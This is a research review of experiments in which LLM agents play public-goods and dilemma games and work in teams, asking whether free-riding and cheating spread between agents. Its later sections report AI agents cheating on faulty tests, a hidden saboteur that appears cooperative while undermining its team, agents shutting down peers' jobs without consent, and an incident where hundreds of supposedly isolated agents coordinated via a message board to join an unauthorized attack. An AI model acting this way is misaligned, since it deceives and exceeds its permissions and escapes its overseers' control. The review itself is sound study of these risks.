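| o3-mini, medium effort | Reasoning | 11.1 | 0% | 100% |
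| o3-mini, low effort | Reasoning | 9.3 | 7.2% | 42.9% |
| o1-preview | Reasoning | 9.2 | 51.4% | 47.6% |
| o1-mini | Reasoning | 5.4 | 69.3% | 28.0% |

The figures are averages over five runs, except for o1-preview and o3-mini at high effort, which had one run each.

The 13-token gap between Llama 3.3 70B and o1-mini doesn't show that free-riding spread, because nobody planted a free-rider in these groups. The o1-mini groups gave less over time, eventually nothing, which could be due to spread or to seven copies of one model reaching the same conclusion separately. One o1-mini agent noted that the others had been giving around 10 tokens and concluded that it would earn most by giving nothing, so it was exploiting its partners' contributions rather than reacting to free-riding.

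The other stated reasons support the same conclusion. Agents whose cooperation declined were 32 percentage points more likely than agents whose cooperation grew to appeal to the Nash equilibrium, the outcome in which no player gains by changing only its own choice, and 28 points more likely to argue for free-riding. Both arguments apply no matter how much the other agents contribute. Still, each agent could see the others' contributions falling, so the experiment can't rule out that some of the decline spread from agent to agent.

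When o3-mini's reasoning effort was raised from low to high, its average contribution rose from 9.3 to 12.6 tokens, although at high effort the agents mostly gave either a lot or very little. At low and medium effort, they gave about 10 tokens almost regardless of what happened. Such agents have a slope near zero, so they would neither give much nor pass free-riding on.

The divide between the two types hasn't held in every later test either, since both always defected in *CoopEval*'s unmodified dilemmas.

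### Groups that decline together

*Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues, December 2025) has a similar problem. In each of ten rounds, three agents chose whether to put 10 points in a pot or keep them. The study tested Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and Mistral Large with multipliers of 1.1, 2.0 and 2.9, in English and Vietnamese. Agents gave more when the multiplier was higher. Roughly 40% to 60% contributed at the start, but the share fell over the rounds, and it fell faster in Vietnamese. The three agents also increasingly made the same choice.

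Huynh and colleagues suggest that the models reacted more pessimistically to early free-riding when they played in Vietnamese, but their design can't test this. If the agents chose independently in the first round, between 78% and 94% of groups would have had at least one free-rider in that round, leaving few groups without one for comparison. The agents also knew that the game would end after round ten, which gave them a reason to stop giving in the last rounds whatever the others did.

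The growing agreement isn't evidence of influence either, because agreement rises as contributions approach zero even among agents that never react to one another. Three agents that each contribute half the time, independently, will all make the same choice in 25% of rounds. If each contributes 5% of the time, they will agree in 86% of rounds.

### Does reasoning make agents react more strongly?

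Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *SODE*, measured something close to a response slope. Their agents played a repeated prisoner's dilemma against scripted partners, some generous and some exploitative. The researchers recorded how often an agent cooperated after mutual cooperation and how often it cooperated after its partner had defected against its cooperation. Since a player gives either everything or nothing, the difference between the two rates is the slope b for a single partner.

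Among the reasoning models, the slope was 0.93 for Qwen3-8B, 0.47 for a small DeepSeek-R1 model and 0.09 for Olmo-3-7B-Think. Among the conventional models, it was 0.14 for Gemma 3 12B and −0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B, which became more cooperative after a betrayal. The reasoning models reacted more strongly on average, but the differences among them were larger than the difference between the two types.

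If these agents treated strangers the same way, then in a chain of Qwen agents, one defection by A would make C 86 percentage points less likely to cooperate with D. The drop would be 22 points with DeepSeek and less than 1 with Olmo. But each agent faced the same partner throughout a match, so the slopes measure retaliation against that partner. An agent that retaliates strongly might still cooperate with a stranger.

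Jung and colleagues also reminded Qwen that the best move for one round might not give the highest total. The gap between its cooperation with generous and exploitative partners then grew from 53 to 80 points, while its slope hardly changed, going from 0.93 to 0.91. The paper's summary table lists a slope of 0.49 without the reminder and 0.91 with it, but the first figure is the average for all three reasoning models and the second is for Qwen alone.

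A fairer test of reasoning compares a model with itself. *The Memory Curse* includes such a test, in which some agents had to reason in writing before each move and others gave only their decision. In its public goods game, agents that could see the last 80 rounds contributed as follows:

| Model | Without written reasoning | With written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 100% | 98% |
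| Mistral 7B | 100% | 50% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 70% | 46% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 14% | 5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 9% | 4% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0% | 53% |

Reasoning lowered giving a lot for two models and raised it a lot for Gemma. The paper concludes that reasoning generally makes the effect of a long memory worse, which is true of most models in this game but not of Gemma. The effect of reasoning also depends on what the agent can see. When Llama 3.3 70B saw no past rounds, it contributed 100% of the time without reasoning and only 3% of the time with it.

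### A longer record usually lowers giving

The main experiment in *The Memory Curse* varied how many past rounds each agent saw, from none to 80. Each of seven models played four games against copies of itself, with the same partners for up to 500 rounds. The prompt gave the probability of another round as 99% and included an instruction to maximize long-run payoff. In the public goods game, three players each had one point to contribute or keep, and contributions were multiplied by 1.5. The table shows how often agents contributed when they reasoned before each move.

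| Model | No past rounds | Last 2 rounds | Last 10 rounds | Last 80 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 11% | 99% | 98% | 98% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 4% | 83% | 63% | 46% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0% | 75% | 23% | 4% |
| Mistral 7B | 66% | 75% | 60% | 50% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8% | 74% | 75% | 53% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 4% | 44% | 20% | 5% |

A short record helped every model, probably because an agent that can't see past rounds can't reward or punish anyone. Beyond two rounds, more memory lowered giving in five of the seven models. Across all four games, the researchers count a decline in 18 of 28 combinations of model and game. Some of these declines are small, such as Mistral 7B's fall from 38% to 35% in one game, but many are very large.

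In the response-slope model, a defection does the same total damage whether it stays in the prompt for two rounds or 80, because a longer record gives each round less weight. Suppose a partner withholds $80 once and then always gives the full amount, and an agent with b = 0.5 responds to its partner's average over all visible rounds. The agent gives $20 less in each of the next two rounds if it sees two rounds, and 50 cents less in each of the next 80 if it sees 80, for a total of $40 in both cases.

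By contrast, an agent that gives nothing as long as it can see any defection withholds far more when it sees a longer record. If it usually gives $80, it withholds $160 with two visible rounds and $6,400 with 80. The large declines therefore suggest that some models give past defections more weight than past cooperation, or that they fall into habits that a long record reinforces. One GPT-OSS-20B agent with a medium-length record decided to contribute only after both of its partners had done so together, a rule that would keep cooperation from resuming if its partners followed it too.

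As the record grew from two rounds to 80, words about cooperation became 57% less frequent in GPT-OSS-20B's written reasoning. Words about betrayal and risk also became slightly less frequent, which doesn't suggest growing suspicion. The longer record seems instead to have displaced plans for future cooperation.

To test this explanation, the researchers trained Mistral 7B on examples of reasoning about the long run. With 80 visible rounds, its contribution rate in the public goods game rose from 50% to 99.9%, and it also cooperated far more in the other three games. But 98% of the training examples ended in a decision to contribute, so the model may simply have learned to cooperate. It also played only against copies of itself, with no planted free-rider.

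### A good record protects, even an invented one

In another test, the researchers kept the record at 80 rounds but replaced the older ones with invented rounds in which both players cooperated. The models played the "trust game", in which two players earn 10 points each if both cooperate and 4 each if both defect, while a player who betrays a cooperative partner earns 20. Llama 3.3 70B cooperated 7% of the time with 80 real rounds, and 97% with two real rounds and 78 invented ones. The same change raised cooperation from 2% to 88% for Llama 4 Scout and from 10% to 84% for Gemma 3 12B.

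Prompt length therefore doesn't explain the fall in cooperation. The invented rounds also did more than hide old defections. Llama 3.3 70B cooperated 51% of the time when it saw only the last two real rounds, and a long run of apparent cooperation raised that rate much further. This fits Chen's finding that agents conform to the history they read, whether or not it is real.

A long memory could thus protect a group from a single defection, because one defection after 78 rounds of cooperation is a small exception in a good record. It could also prolong the damage where defection is already common, because agents still see the old defections in the record after their partners have improved. The large cuts in Lai and colleagues' chain, where an agent's whole record consisted of one bad partner, may therefore not be typical of agents with more experience.

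### Long-memory agents as bad partners

*The Memory Curse* also paired agents that saw two rounds of history with copies that saw 80. The long-memory copies cooperated less, so they acted somewhat like planted defectors. Pairs of short-memory agents serve as a matched control. The table shows how often agents cooperated in the trust game. The last column, calculated from the others, is the short-memory agent's drop in cooperation divided by its partner's shortfall, both relative to a pair of short-memory agents.

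| Model | Both have short memory | Short-memory agent with a long-memory partner | Its long-memory partner | Response slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 52% | 32% | 13% | 0.51 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 51% | 38% | 18% | 0.39 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 45% | 32% | 4% | 0.31 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 29% | 22% | 5% | 0.27 |
| Mistral 7B | 38% | 41% | 31% | −0.40 |

Four of the five models became less cooperative when they had a less cooperative partner, and their slopes were close to those of the Zurich students. Mistral had a negative slope, but it is unreliable because Mistral's long-memory copies were only slightly less cooperative.

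The paper reports that even one long-memory agent sets off "social contagion" in the three-player public goods game, but the evidence for this is mixed. With GPT-OSS-20B, the group's contribution rate fell from 47% to 28% when one agent had a long memory. If that agent had contributed nothing and the other two had carried on as before, the rate would have been 32%, so the other two must have contributed less. But this extra drop is small, and most of the decline could have come from the long-memory agent itself. Groups of Llama 4 Scout agents contributed slightly more when one had a long memory, and Llama 3.3 70B groups didn't change.

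The paper gives separate figures for the remaining agent in groups where two of the three had long memories. For GPT-OSS-20B and Mistral 7B, these figures imply slopes of about 0.2, at which free-riding would fade quickly with distance. But all three agents shared a pot, so these estimates apply only to the direct effect.

### How the power to punish works

The group with punishment in Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' game follows the design of an experiment that Gürerk and colleagues ran with people in 2006. Once everyone has contributed, each member gets another 20 tokens to keep or spend on rewarding or punishing other members. Each token spent on a reward gives the recipient one token, while each token spent on a punishment takes three from its target.

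A small fine from each of the other agents is enough to make free-riding unprofitable. If all seven agents join this group, each contributed token returns 1.6/7, or about 0.23 tokens, to the agent that gave it. An agent that keeps all 20 tokens instead of contributing them gains about 15.4. If the other six each spend one token to punish it, the agent loses 18 tokens. But each of the six would be better off leaving the cost to the others, so a group can fail to punish for the same reason it fails to contribute.

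People in the original experiment used about 1.7 punishments for every reward, while every LLM used more rewards than punishments. GPT-4o didn't punish at all, and Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3 used about one punishment for every 20 rewards.

The conventional models had no free-riders to deal with, so their results don't show that rewards keep free-riders in check. GPT-4o-mini agents chose the group without punishment 41% of the time and still never free-rode, so the threat of a fine can't be the main reason they contributed. The researchers allowed fines in every game and report no comparison games without that option. With o3-mini at medium reasoning effort, all the agents chose the group with punishment and punished more often than most models, but they contributed only about 11 tokens on average.

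Being able to choose a group may protect contributors better than the fines do. Each group has its own pot, so a free-rider in one can't share in the other's contributions. Contributors could in principle escape a free-rider by switching groups, but a malicious agent could follow them every round. Fines wouldn't stop it, but they would lower its earnings and make it less attractive for others to copy.

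A useful test would be to plant one such agent in a Llama 3.3 70B group, with and without the power to punish, and compare what the other six give. A lower slope with punishment would show that punishment limits the spread. The closest evidence so far is the change in Qwen Plus's generosity under Seyedin and colleagues' elected manager, but its partners were also more cooperative, which may explain part of that change.

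### What steadfast cooperators could do

An agent that keeps giving regardless of what its partners do has a slope of zero, so free-riding stops spreading along a chain when it reaches that agent. In a shared pot, such an agent raises the average that the others respond to. In the earlier group of five, agents usually give $80 and one gives nothing. The table shows how far each ordinary agent eventually cuts its giving if two of the other four always give $80.

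| Response slope | No steadfast cooperators | Two steadfast cooperators |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $16 | $11.40 |
| 0.8 | $40 | $20 |
| 1 | $80 | $26.70 |

Two steadfast cooperators make a modest difference when the others respond weakly. When the others fully copy the average, they prevent a complete collapse.

Jung and colleagues tested a similar idea with groups of five agents. In each episode, every agent played a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with each of the other four. The agents didn't know who they were facing, and could see only their current match and anonymous records of earlier episodes. In some groups, two of the five had instructions to be "resilient cooperators", who cooperate by default, forgive occasional defections and don't defect near the end. The prompt let them retaliate briefly, for example by defecting for one round, so they weren't fully steadfast.

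The next table compares ordinary agents in these groups with those in groups without resilient cooperators. The slopes come from the games against scripted partners.

| Model | Response slope | Change in ordinary agents' cooperation | Change in their first defection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.93 | +14.2 points | 1.3 rounds later |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.47 | +11.8 points | 0.5 rounds later |
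| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 0.09 | +0.9 points | Almost none |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.14 | −8.9 points | 2.9 rounds earlier |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.28 | −11.5 points | Almost none |

Resilient cooperators clearly delayed the first defection in only two of the five models. Those two had the steepest slopes, which makes sense because an agent that reacts strongly to its partner will respond to cooperation as well as defection. Llama, which became more cooperative after a betrayal, became less cooperative among cooperators. Gemma fits the pattern less well. Jung and colleagues describe the difference as one between reasoning and conventional models, but with so few models, the slope explains it about equally well.

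These results don't establish that cooperation spread beyond the resilient cooperators' own matches. Each ordinary agent played two of its four matches against resilient cooperators, so Qwen's average increase of 14 points could come entirely from a 28-point increase in those two. Jung and colleagues don't separately report the matches between ordinary agents, where an increase would show that agents carried cooperation over to other partners.

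The resilient cooperators also cooperated less when three of their four partners were ordinary agents than when the whole group consisted of resilient cooperators. The drop was 3.5 points for Qwen, 19 for DeepSeek and 23.5 for Gemma, whose resilient cooperators also first defected 6.5 rounds earlier. The prompt and the model were the same in both cases, so the difference came from their partners. Some of the drop was the brief retaliation that the prompt allowed, but telling an agent to be steadfast doesn't make its cooperation independent of its partners' behaviour.

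None of the groups contained a planted defector, and all five models are small. It is still unknown whether a few steadfast cooperators can protect a group of larger, newer models from a malicious agent.

### Strategies written as code

Most of these experiments infer an agent's response from its choices. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis and colleagues could read the response directly, because they asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini to describe a strategy for a game in words and then turn it into a short computer program. Half of the prompts asked for a cooperative strategy, using words such as "altruistic", and half for a selfish one. Each model wrote 512 strategies of each kind for each of three games. The programs then played one another in groups of up to 256 without further calls to the models, which would have been too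 expensive at that scale.

In the public goods game, players either contributed or kept their money for 20 rounds. They saw only how many others had contributed, and the multiplier was 2. For each model, the paper prints the cooperative strategy closest to the average. All three use thresholds:

- Claude's strategy always contributes if at least half of the others did so in the previous round. Below that, it contributes with a probability that falls in steps from 70% to 25%.
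- GPT's contributes if at least half of the whole group did, counting itself.
- Gemini's contributes as long as the number of other contributors is at least half the group's size. Once the number falls short, it stops, and then has a 50% chance of trying again each round.

A lone free-rider would have no effect on any of these three programs, even in a group of four. Each of the other three agents would still have two fellow contributors, which is enough for all three programs to keep contributing. With two free-riders, each remaining agent would have only one. GPT's strategy would keep contributing, Claude's would contribute 70% of the time and Gemini's would stop. A single response slope describes these strategies poorly because free-riding has no effect up to a threshold and a large effect beyond it.

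These printed programs may be more tolerant than others the models wrote. The researchers also recorded how every strategy responded to thousands of possible histories in four-player games. Gemini's cooperative strategies were on average closest to a rule of contributing only if all three other players had, under which one free-rider is enough to stop contributions. Claude's and GPT's were closest to contributing if at least one other player had.

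The selfish strategies can be much less forgiving. In GPT's printed example, the program stops contributing for the rest of the game once fewer than half of the others have contributed for two rounds in a row. A brief dip in contributions early in the game could therefore have a permanent effect.

### Mixing exploitative and cooperative strategies

Willis and colleagues then mixed each model's selfish and cooperative strategies in different proportions. With Claude and GPT, the group's welfare collapsed when the share of cooperative strategies fell to around 40%. Welfare in this game rises in direct proportion to the number of contributions, so it would have fallen steadily as the share of selfish strategies grew if the cooperative ones had ignored them. A collapse is what we would expect if many cooperative strategies stop contributing once too few others do, so it is good evidence that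 free-riding can spread to them.

Gemini's groups did well even when every strategy was selfish, mainly because its selfish strategies were more likely to contribute in the first round. But its cooperative strategies were less cooperative than the other two models'. A model's behaviour when asked to be generous is therefore a poor predictor of how its groups cope with selfish members.

The researchers also simulated 512 users who could switch models or kinds of prompt. Users were more likely to copy someone who had earned more. The table shows the result after 2,000 rounds of copying. Welfare is 0% at the lowest total the group could earn and 100% at the highest.

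| Game | Cooperative prompts, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Cooperative prompts, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Collective risk (half the group must contribute) | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Common-pool resource | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

In groups of 64, selfish prompts took over and the public good almost disappeared. Part of this spread came from users copying high earners rather than from the programs reacting to one another. In small groups, some cooperative users happened to play mostly with one another and earned enough for others to copy them.

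Larger groups also weaken the incentive to contribute. With a multiplier of 2, a contributor gets back 50 cents of each dollar in a group of four but only 3 cents in a group of 64. A large group therefore makes one free-rider barely noticeable to agents that react to the average, but it also makes free-riding more profitable for everyone who considers copying it. Large groups still did badly when the researchers had each user play 16 games between switches instead of four, and when they changed how strongly earnings influenced copying.

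## Whether the game results carry over to agents at work

The response slope b is based on dollar amounts, but agents that write software or book appointments make no contributions that can be measured in dollars. The closest equivalent is effort that helps the whole group, such as testing the finished program or leaving a shared budget for more urgent work. Recent studies have found that groups of agents often do worse than a single agent, and that planting one faulty or dishonest member in a team can do a lot of damage. But they offer little evidence that the damage comes from other members becoming less willing to contribute.

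### What changes when agents have a job

Most game prompts state the payoff of each choice, so an agent can work out that free-riding earns more. A coding agent usually gets a task without stated payoffs and has no obvious reward for skipping a test. It may also work for hours between contacts with a colleague, so one bad encounter would make up a much smaller part of its record than in Lai and colleagues' chain.

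Agents at work can also pass on much more than a low contribution, including buggy code, false claims, instructions and methods of cheating. But they can hide more too. Every player in a game sees the size of the pot, while an agent's shortcut at work stays in its own record unless the agent mentions it or someone inspects its files.

Agents at work also have assigned roles, so one may neglect a shared problem because a manager told it to work on something else. A person overseeing the team can also remove a bad agent, which players in these games can't do. Most of the experiments below leave that person out, so they may overstate the damage in a well-supervised team.

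### Nine agents that check less than one

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared a single coding agent with a team of one manager and eight coders, none of them planted to misbehave. All the agents ran the same Claude model. In one task, they wrote a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient or less. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95% of cases meant treating at least 27 people, at an average cost of at least $1,445 per patient. The agents could not meet both targets and had to choose between saving money and catching cases.

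With Claude Mythos Preview, the teams' programs had a detection rate 59 percentage points lower than that of the single agents' programs. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but about 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17 points.

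Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency to leave a problem to others who are present. They had a model read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the finished program, noticed that it harmed patients and tried to fix it. Teams running Mythos Preview did each of these things less often than a lone agent, even though a team has nine chances to do them. The table shows how much of the single agent's advantage remains after accounting for these behaviours, averaged across models.

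| Behaviours accounted for | Single agent's remaining advantage |
|---|---|
| None | 24.1 points |
| Testing | 18.4 points |
| Testing and noticing harm | 16.8 points |
| Testing, noticing harm and trying to fix it | 3.9 points |

The three behaviours account for 84% of the advantage, but more than half of the advantage disappears only when the last one is included. The 84% may be an overestimate, because the model that labelled the transcripts had access to each program's performance, although it had to support every label with a quotation. On the recommender task, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7.

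This looks like free-riding on other agents' vigilance, but it isn't evidence that free-riding spread. The coders could not message one another, and the experimenters gave them no careless colleague to imitate. Each was assigned one part of the program and tended to stay within it. In the response-slope model, dividing up the work lowered the usual amount u, but the experiment doesn't show how strongly one coder would react to another's carelessness.

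The remedies also differ from those in a public goods game. Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for safety did not close the sepsis gap. Putting one coder in charge of the whole system's safety, with permission to change anyone's code, worked much better, especially when that coder also wrote a safety specification. One diligent agent can be enough because a team needs to find each fault only once. Economists call this a best-shot public good, since the result depends on the largest contribution instead of the total. A free-rider does little harm in this case if another agent does the checking.

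### One agent for each user

Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, studied a setting with more conflict, in which each agent works for a different person. They compared teams of these agents with a single coordinator that served everyone, using 77 scenarios in four environments. In one environment, 4 to 16 researchers shared an overnight budget of AI tokens that was too small for all their jobs. In one of its scenarios, four users wanted 288 million tokens but had 100 million to share. The table shows the value of the completed work as a share of the best possible result.

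| Who managed the jobs | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| One coordinator for all users | 64% | 32% |
| One agent per user, with messages | 30% | 12% |
| One agent per user, without messages | 7% | 2% |

Greed doesn't seem to have been the main problem, even though the setting resembles a common-pool game. Many agents in the larger teams never did anything. With Sonnet 5, the share that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of 16, or from about 2.6 active agents per team to 1.6, although the two team sizes used different scenarios. Idleness is a poor way to free-ride, because an idle agent leaves its own user's jobs unmanaged.

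GPT and Qwen agents harmed their peers by shutting down or shrinking other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Yet within the same scenario, runs with this interference usually scored higher than runs without it. How an agent treats its peers therefore doesn't reliably predict how well the group does.

When groups ordered food or booked trips, agents often acted before they had read their messages. In 94% to 99% of runs, one user's special request was sent in time to the agent placing the order, but it was in that agent's context in only 47% to 67% of runs. Agents honoured the request 56% to 68% of the time when they had it in context, and 19% to 36% when they didn't. When Paliskara and colleagues reran failed Opus 5 cases and blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages, 73% succeeded, compared with 46% when they reran them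 without the block.

The scenarios show that separate agents can serve a group badly. But none of them contained a planted bad agent, so they can't show whether one agent's idleness or interference made others behave the same way.

### Identical copies can fail together

Copies of one model may make the same mistake even if they don't influence one another. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine agents each chose between two services, A, which could complete six jobs, and B, which could complete two. The agents had identical prompts, including a record that A had just completed a job, and they couldn't see one another's choices. In all 24 groups of Claude Haiku agents that saw this record, all nine chose A, so three jobs failed in each group while B went unused. Someone who saw only the choices might conclude that a preference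 for A had spread from agent to agent.

A prompt that mentions a group could have a similar effect. *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) measured loafing that begins before any agent has sent a message, in response to only a description of a group. If a model reacts this way, all its copies will slack off at once, which will look like contagion.

Shared circumstances can also make cheating look contagious when it isn't. Suppose no agent influences another, but half of all teams get a task that is impossible to do honestly. Each agent on those teams cheats 80% of the time, while each agent on the other teams cheats 10% of the time. If you pick two teammates at random, the second will cheat 72% of the time when the first cheats, but only 23% of the time when the first is honest. This effect could explain part of the large difference that Vaid found between agents with and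 without a cheating neighbour, because cheating was common on one programming problem and absent on another.

Real influence between agents is still plausible. *The amplifier effect of artificial agents in social contagion* (2025) found that LLM agents were substantially easier to influence than people, but notes that measuring this on real platforms would require separating influence from similarity between agents and from the way they form links. *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits* (2026) reports that ordinary agents drifted towards antisocial behaviour in repeated three-player games, and calls this contagion. Drift alone doesn't establish influence, though, because each copy could have had that tendency from the start.

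### A teammate that admits to cheating

Random assignment can distinguish agents' influence on each other from a tendency they share. *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026) placed three real agents in a team with a scripted fourth that posted about cheating on a faulty test. Being in a team without such a message changed the agents' behaviour little, which suggests that group membership alone does not have a strong effect.

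Of the 420 real agents in teams with the scripted cheat, 332 read its message. Some later described cheating as "the team norm" or an established practice, and one concluded that the message validated its approach. Chen found similar conformity in agents that read a history of their group's behaviour, but here some agents inferred a norm from a single message.

Cheating had little chance to spread further. In the public goods chain, B's low contribution affects C's earnings even if B says nothing. Here, an agent's cheating could influence its teammates only if the agent posted about it, and agents in just 9 of the 140 teams posted anything. To test for influence between real agents, the study compared DeepSeek agents in teams where another real agent had posted. Of those that read the post, 65.2% cheated (30 of 46), compared with 60.0% of those that didn't read it (15 of 25).

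This is the closest thing to a second-order test in a work setting, but it is far too small to settle the question. Even assuming the agents are independent, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −18 to +29 points. Most posts in the experiment also warned about the faulty test, so reading one wouldn't necessarily encourage cheating.

A bad teammate may also hide what it is doing. In *Bad Apples in the Kitchen* (2026), a misaligned agent stays cooperative in the chat while its actions work against the team. Teammates then have to monitor each other's actions, which takes effort even when the team has no bad member.

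### Faulty work and false claims

A faulty agent can harm a team without making anyone else less willing to work. In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) put one error-prone agent in each of six multi-agent systems. Performance fell by 23.7% in systems where each agent hands its work to the next, 10.5% where agents talk as equals and 5.5% in hierarchies. Among tasks, the drop was largest in programming (22.6%) and smallest in translation (4.7%).

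The errors spread through the agents' work. In the hierarchies, a higher-level agent saw several answers to the same question, which made one wrong answer easier to catch. With only two systems of each kind to compare, the results can't rule out that this duplication matters more than the hierarchy. Adding an inspector and encouraging agents to challenge one another recovered up to 96.4% of the lost performance in the two most vulnerable systems. Free-riding in the games is harder to undo than faulty code, because checking can't recover money that a free-rider has kept.

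A network's shape affects how false claims spread through messages. In *NetSafe* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), six agents running GPT-4o-mini answered questions over ten turns, reading their neighbours' answers between turns. One agent argued for false answers. The table shows the average accuracy of the other five.

| Network | Facts, first turn | Facts, tenth turn | Drop on facts | Drop on maths |
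|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 93.5% | 84.2% | 9.3 points | 2.8 points |
| Everyone linked | 94.1% | 80.4% | 13.7 points | 1.2 points |
| Ring | 93.9% | 78.2% | 15.7 points | 3.2 points |
| Binary tree | 93.9% | 75.0% | 18.8 points | 4.6 points |
| Star | 95.0% | 66.8% | 28.2 points | 2.0 points |

The fully linked group lost less than half as much accuracy on facts as the star, and it lost the least on maths, although Yu and colleagues conclude that highly connected networks are more vulnerable. The fully linked group may have lost less because each ordinary agent in it also hears from four others that are trying to answer correctly. The same dilution weakens a single free-rider's effect in the response-slope model. The drops are measured from the first turn, so they include any change that ten turns of discussion would have caused anyway.

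When the planted agent spread prejudice or harmful material instead of false facts, the other agents jointly resisted the material. Models that have learned to reject such material may stop it from spreading but still pass on plausible factual errors.

Instructions can also spread beyond direct neighbours. In *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues (2025) simulated a laboratory staffed by seven agents, one of which received harmful instructions that sometimes passed through several others. But the agents were following or relaying a request, not reacting to a bad partner.

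Without a defence, the group avoided the harmful outcome in 76.7% of runs. The most effective defence raised this to 90% by giving each agent an invented memory of resisting a suspicious message and warning others. The invented cooperative rounds in *The Memory Curse* changed behaviour in a similar way. With some models, however, the defences also made agents less willing to follow unusual but harmless instructions.

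### How joining spread among agents in contact

The largest case is a real incident. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research examined it on OpenAI's premises. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents meant to work in isolation had made contact through a message board. About 700 of them joined an attack that was outside their instructions.

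About 20% of the agents on the board were taking part before one of them confirmed a breakthrough. Participation then climbed rapidly, and over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during this period joined. The messages mattered because they told agents what others had found and what they could do next. Instructions also travelled several steps. Nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had at some point received assignments that traced back, directly or through others, to one coordinator.

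It is much less clear whether willingness spread too. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of one model, and many had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, which gave them the same reason to look for a way around the rules. Agents usually found the board through this search, so those in contact were self-selected. Among 100 that joined during the peak hour, 97 wanted information about how their own work would be scored. Only 25 mentioned an assignment or division of labour, and 21 mentioned helping peers or the group. These categories overlap, and a model assigned them; the investigators did not check its assignments in detail.

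One agent gave both kinds of reason ("task impossible, peers doing it"). To separate the two, researchers would need to give the same model the same impossible tasks with no board, or with a board where nobody mentioned an attack. Wijk and colleagues had no access to the main model and could not run that comparison.

The agents also didn't seem to free-ride on one another's work, and some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest. In a public goods game, they would count as a highly cooperative group, but in this case more free-riding would probably have reduced the harm.

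The investigators could tell copying from independent invention in at least one case by reading the transcripts. Two agents set up personal mailboxes on the board about five hours apart, apparently without the second knowing about the first. Roughly eight hours later, another agent inspected an existing mailbox, reasoned that it would adopt the new convention, and made its own. A graph of the number of mailboxes over time would have shown the same steady rise whether agents invented the idea or copied it.
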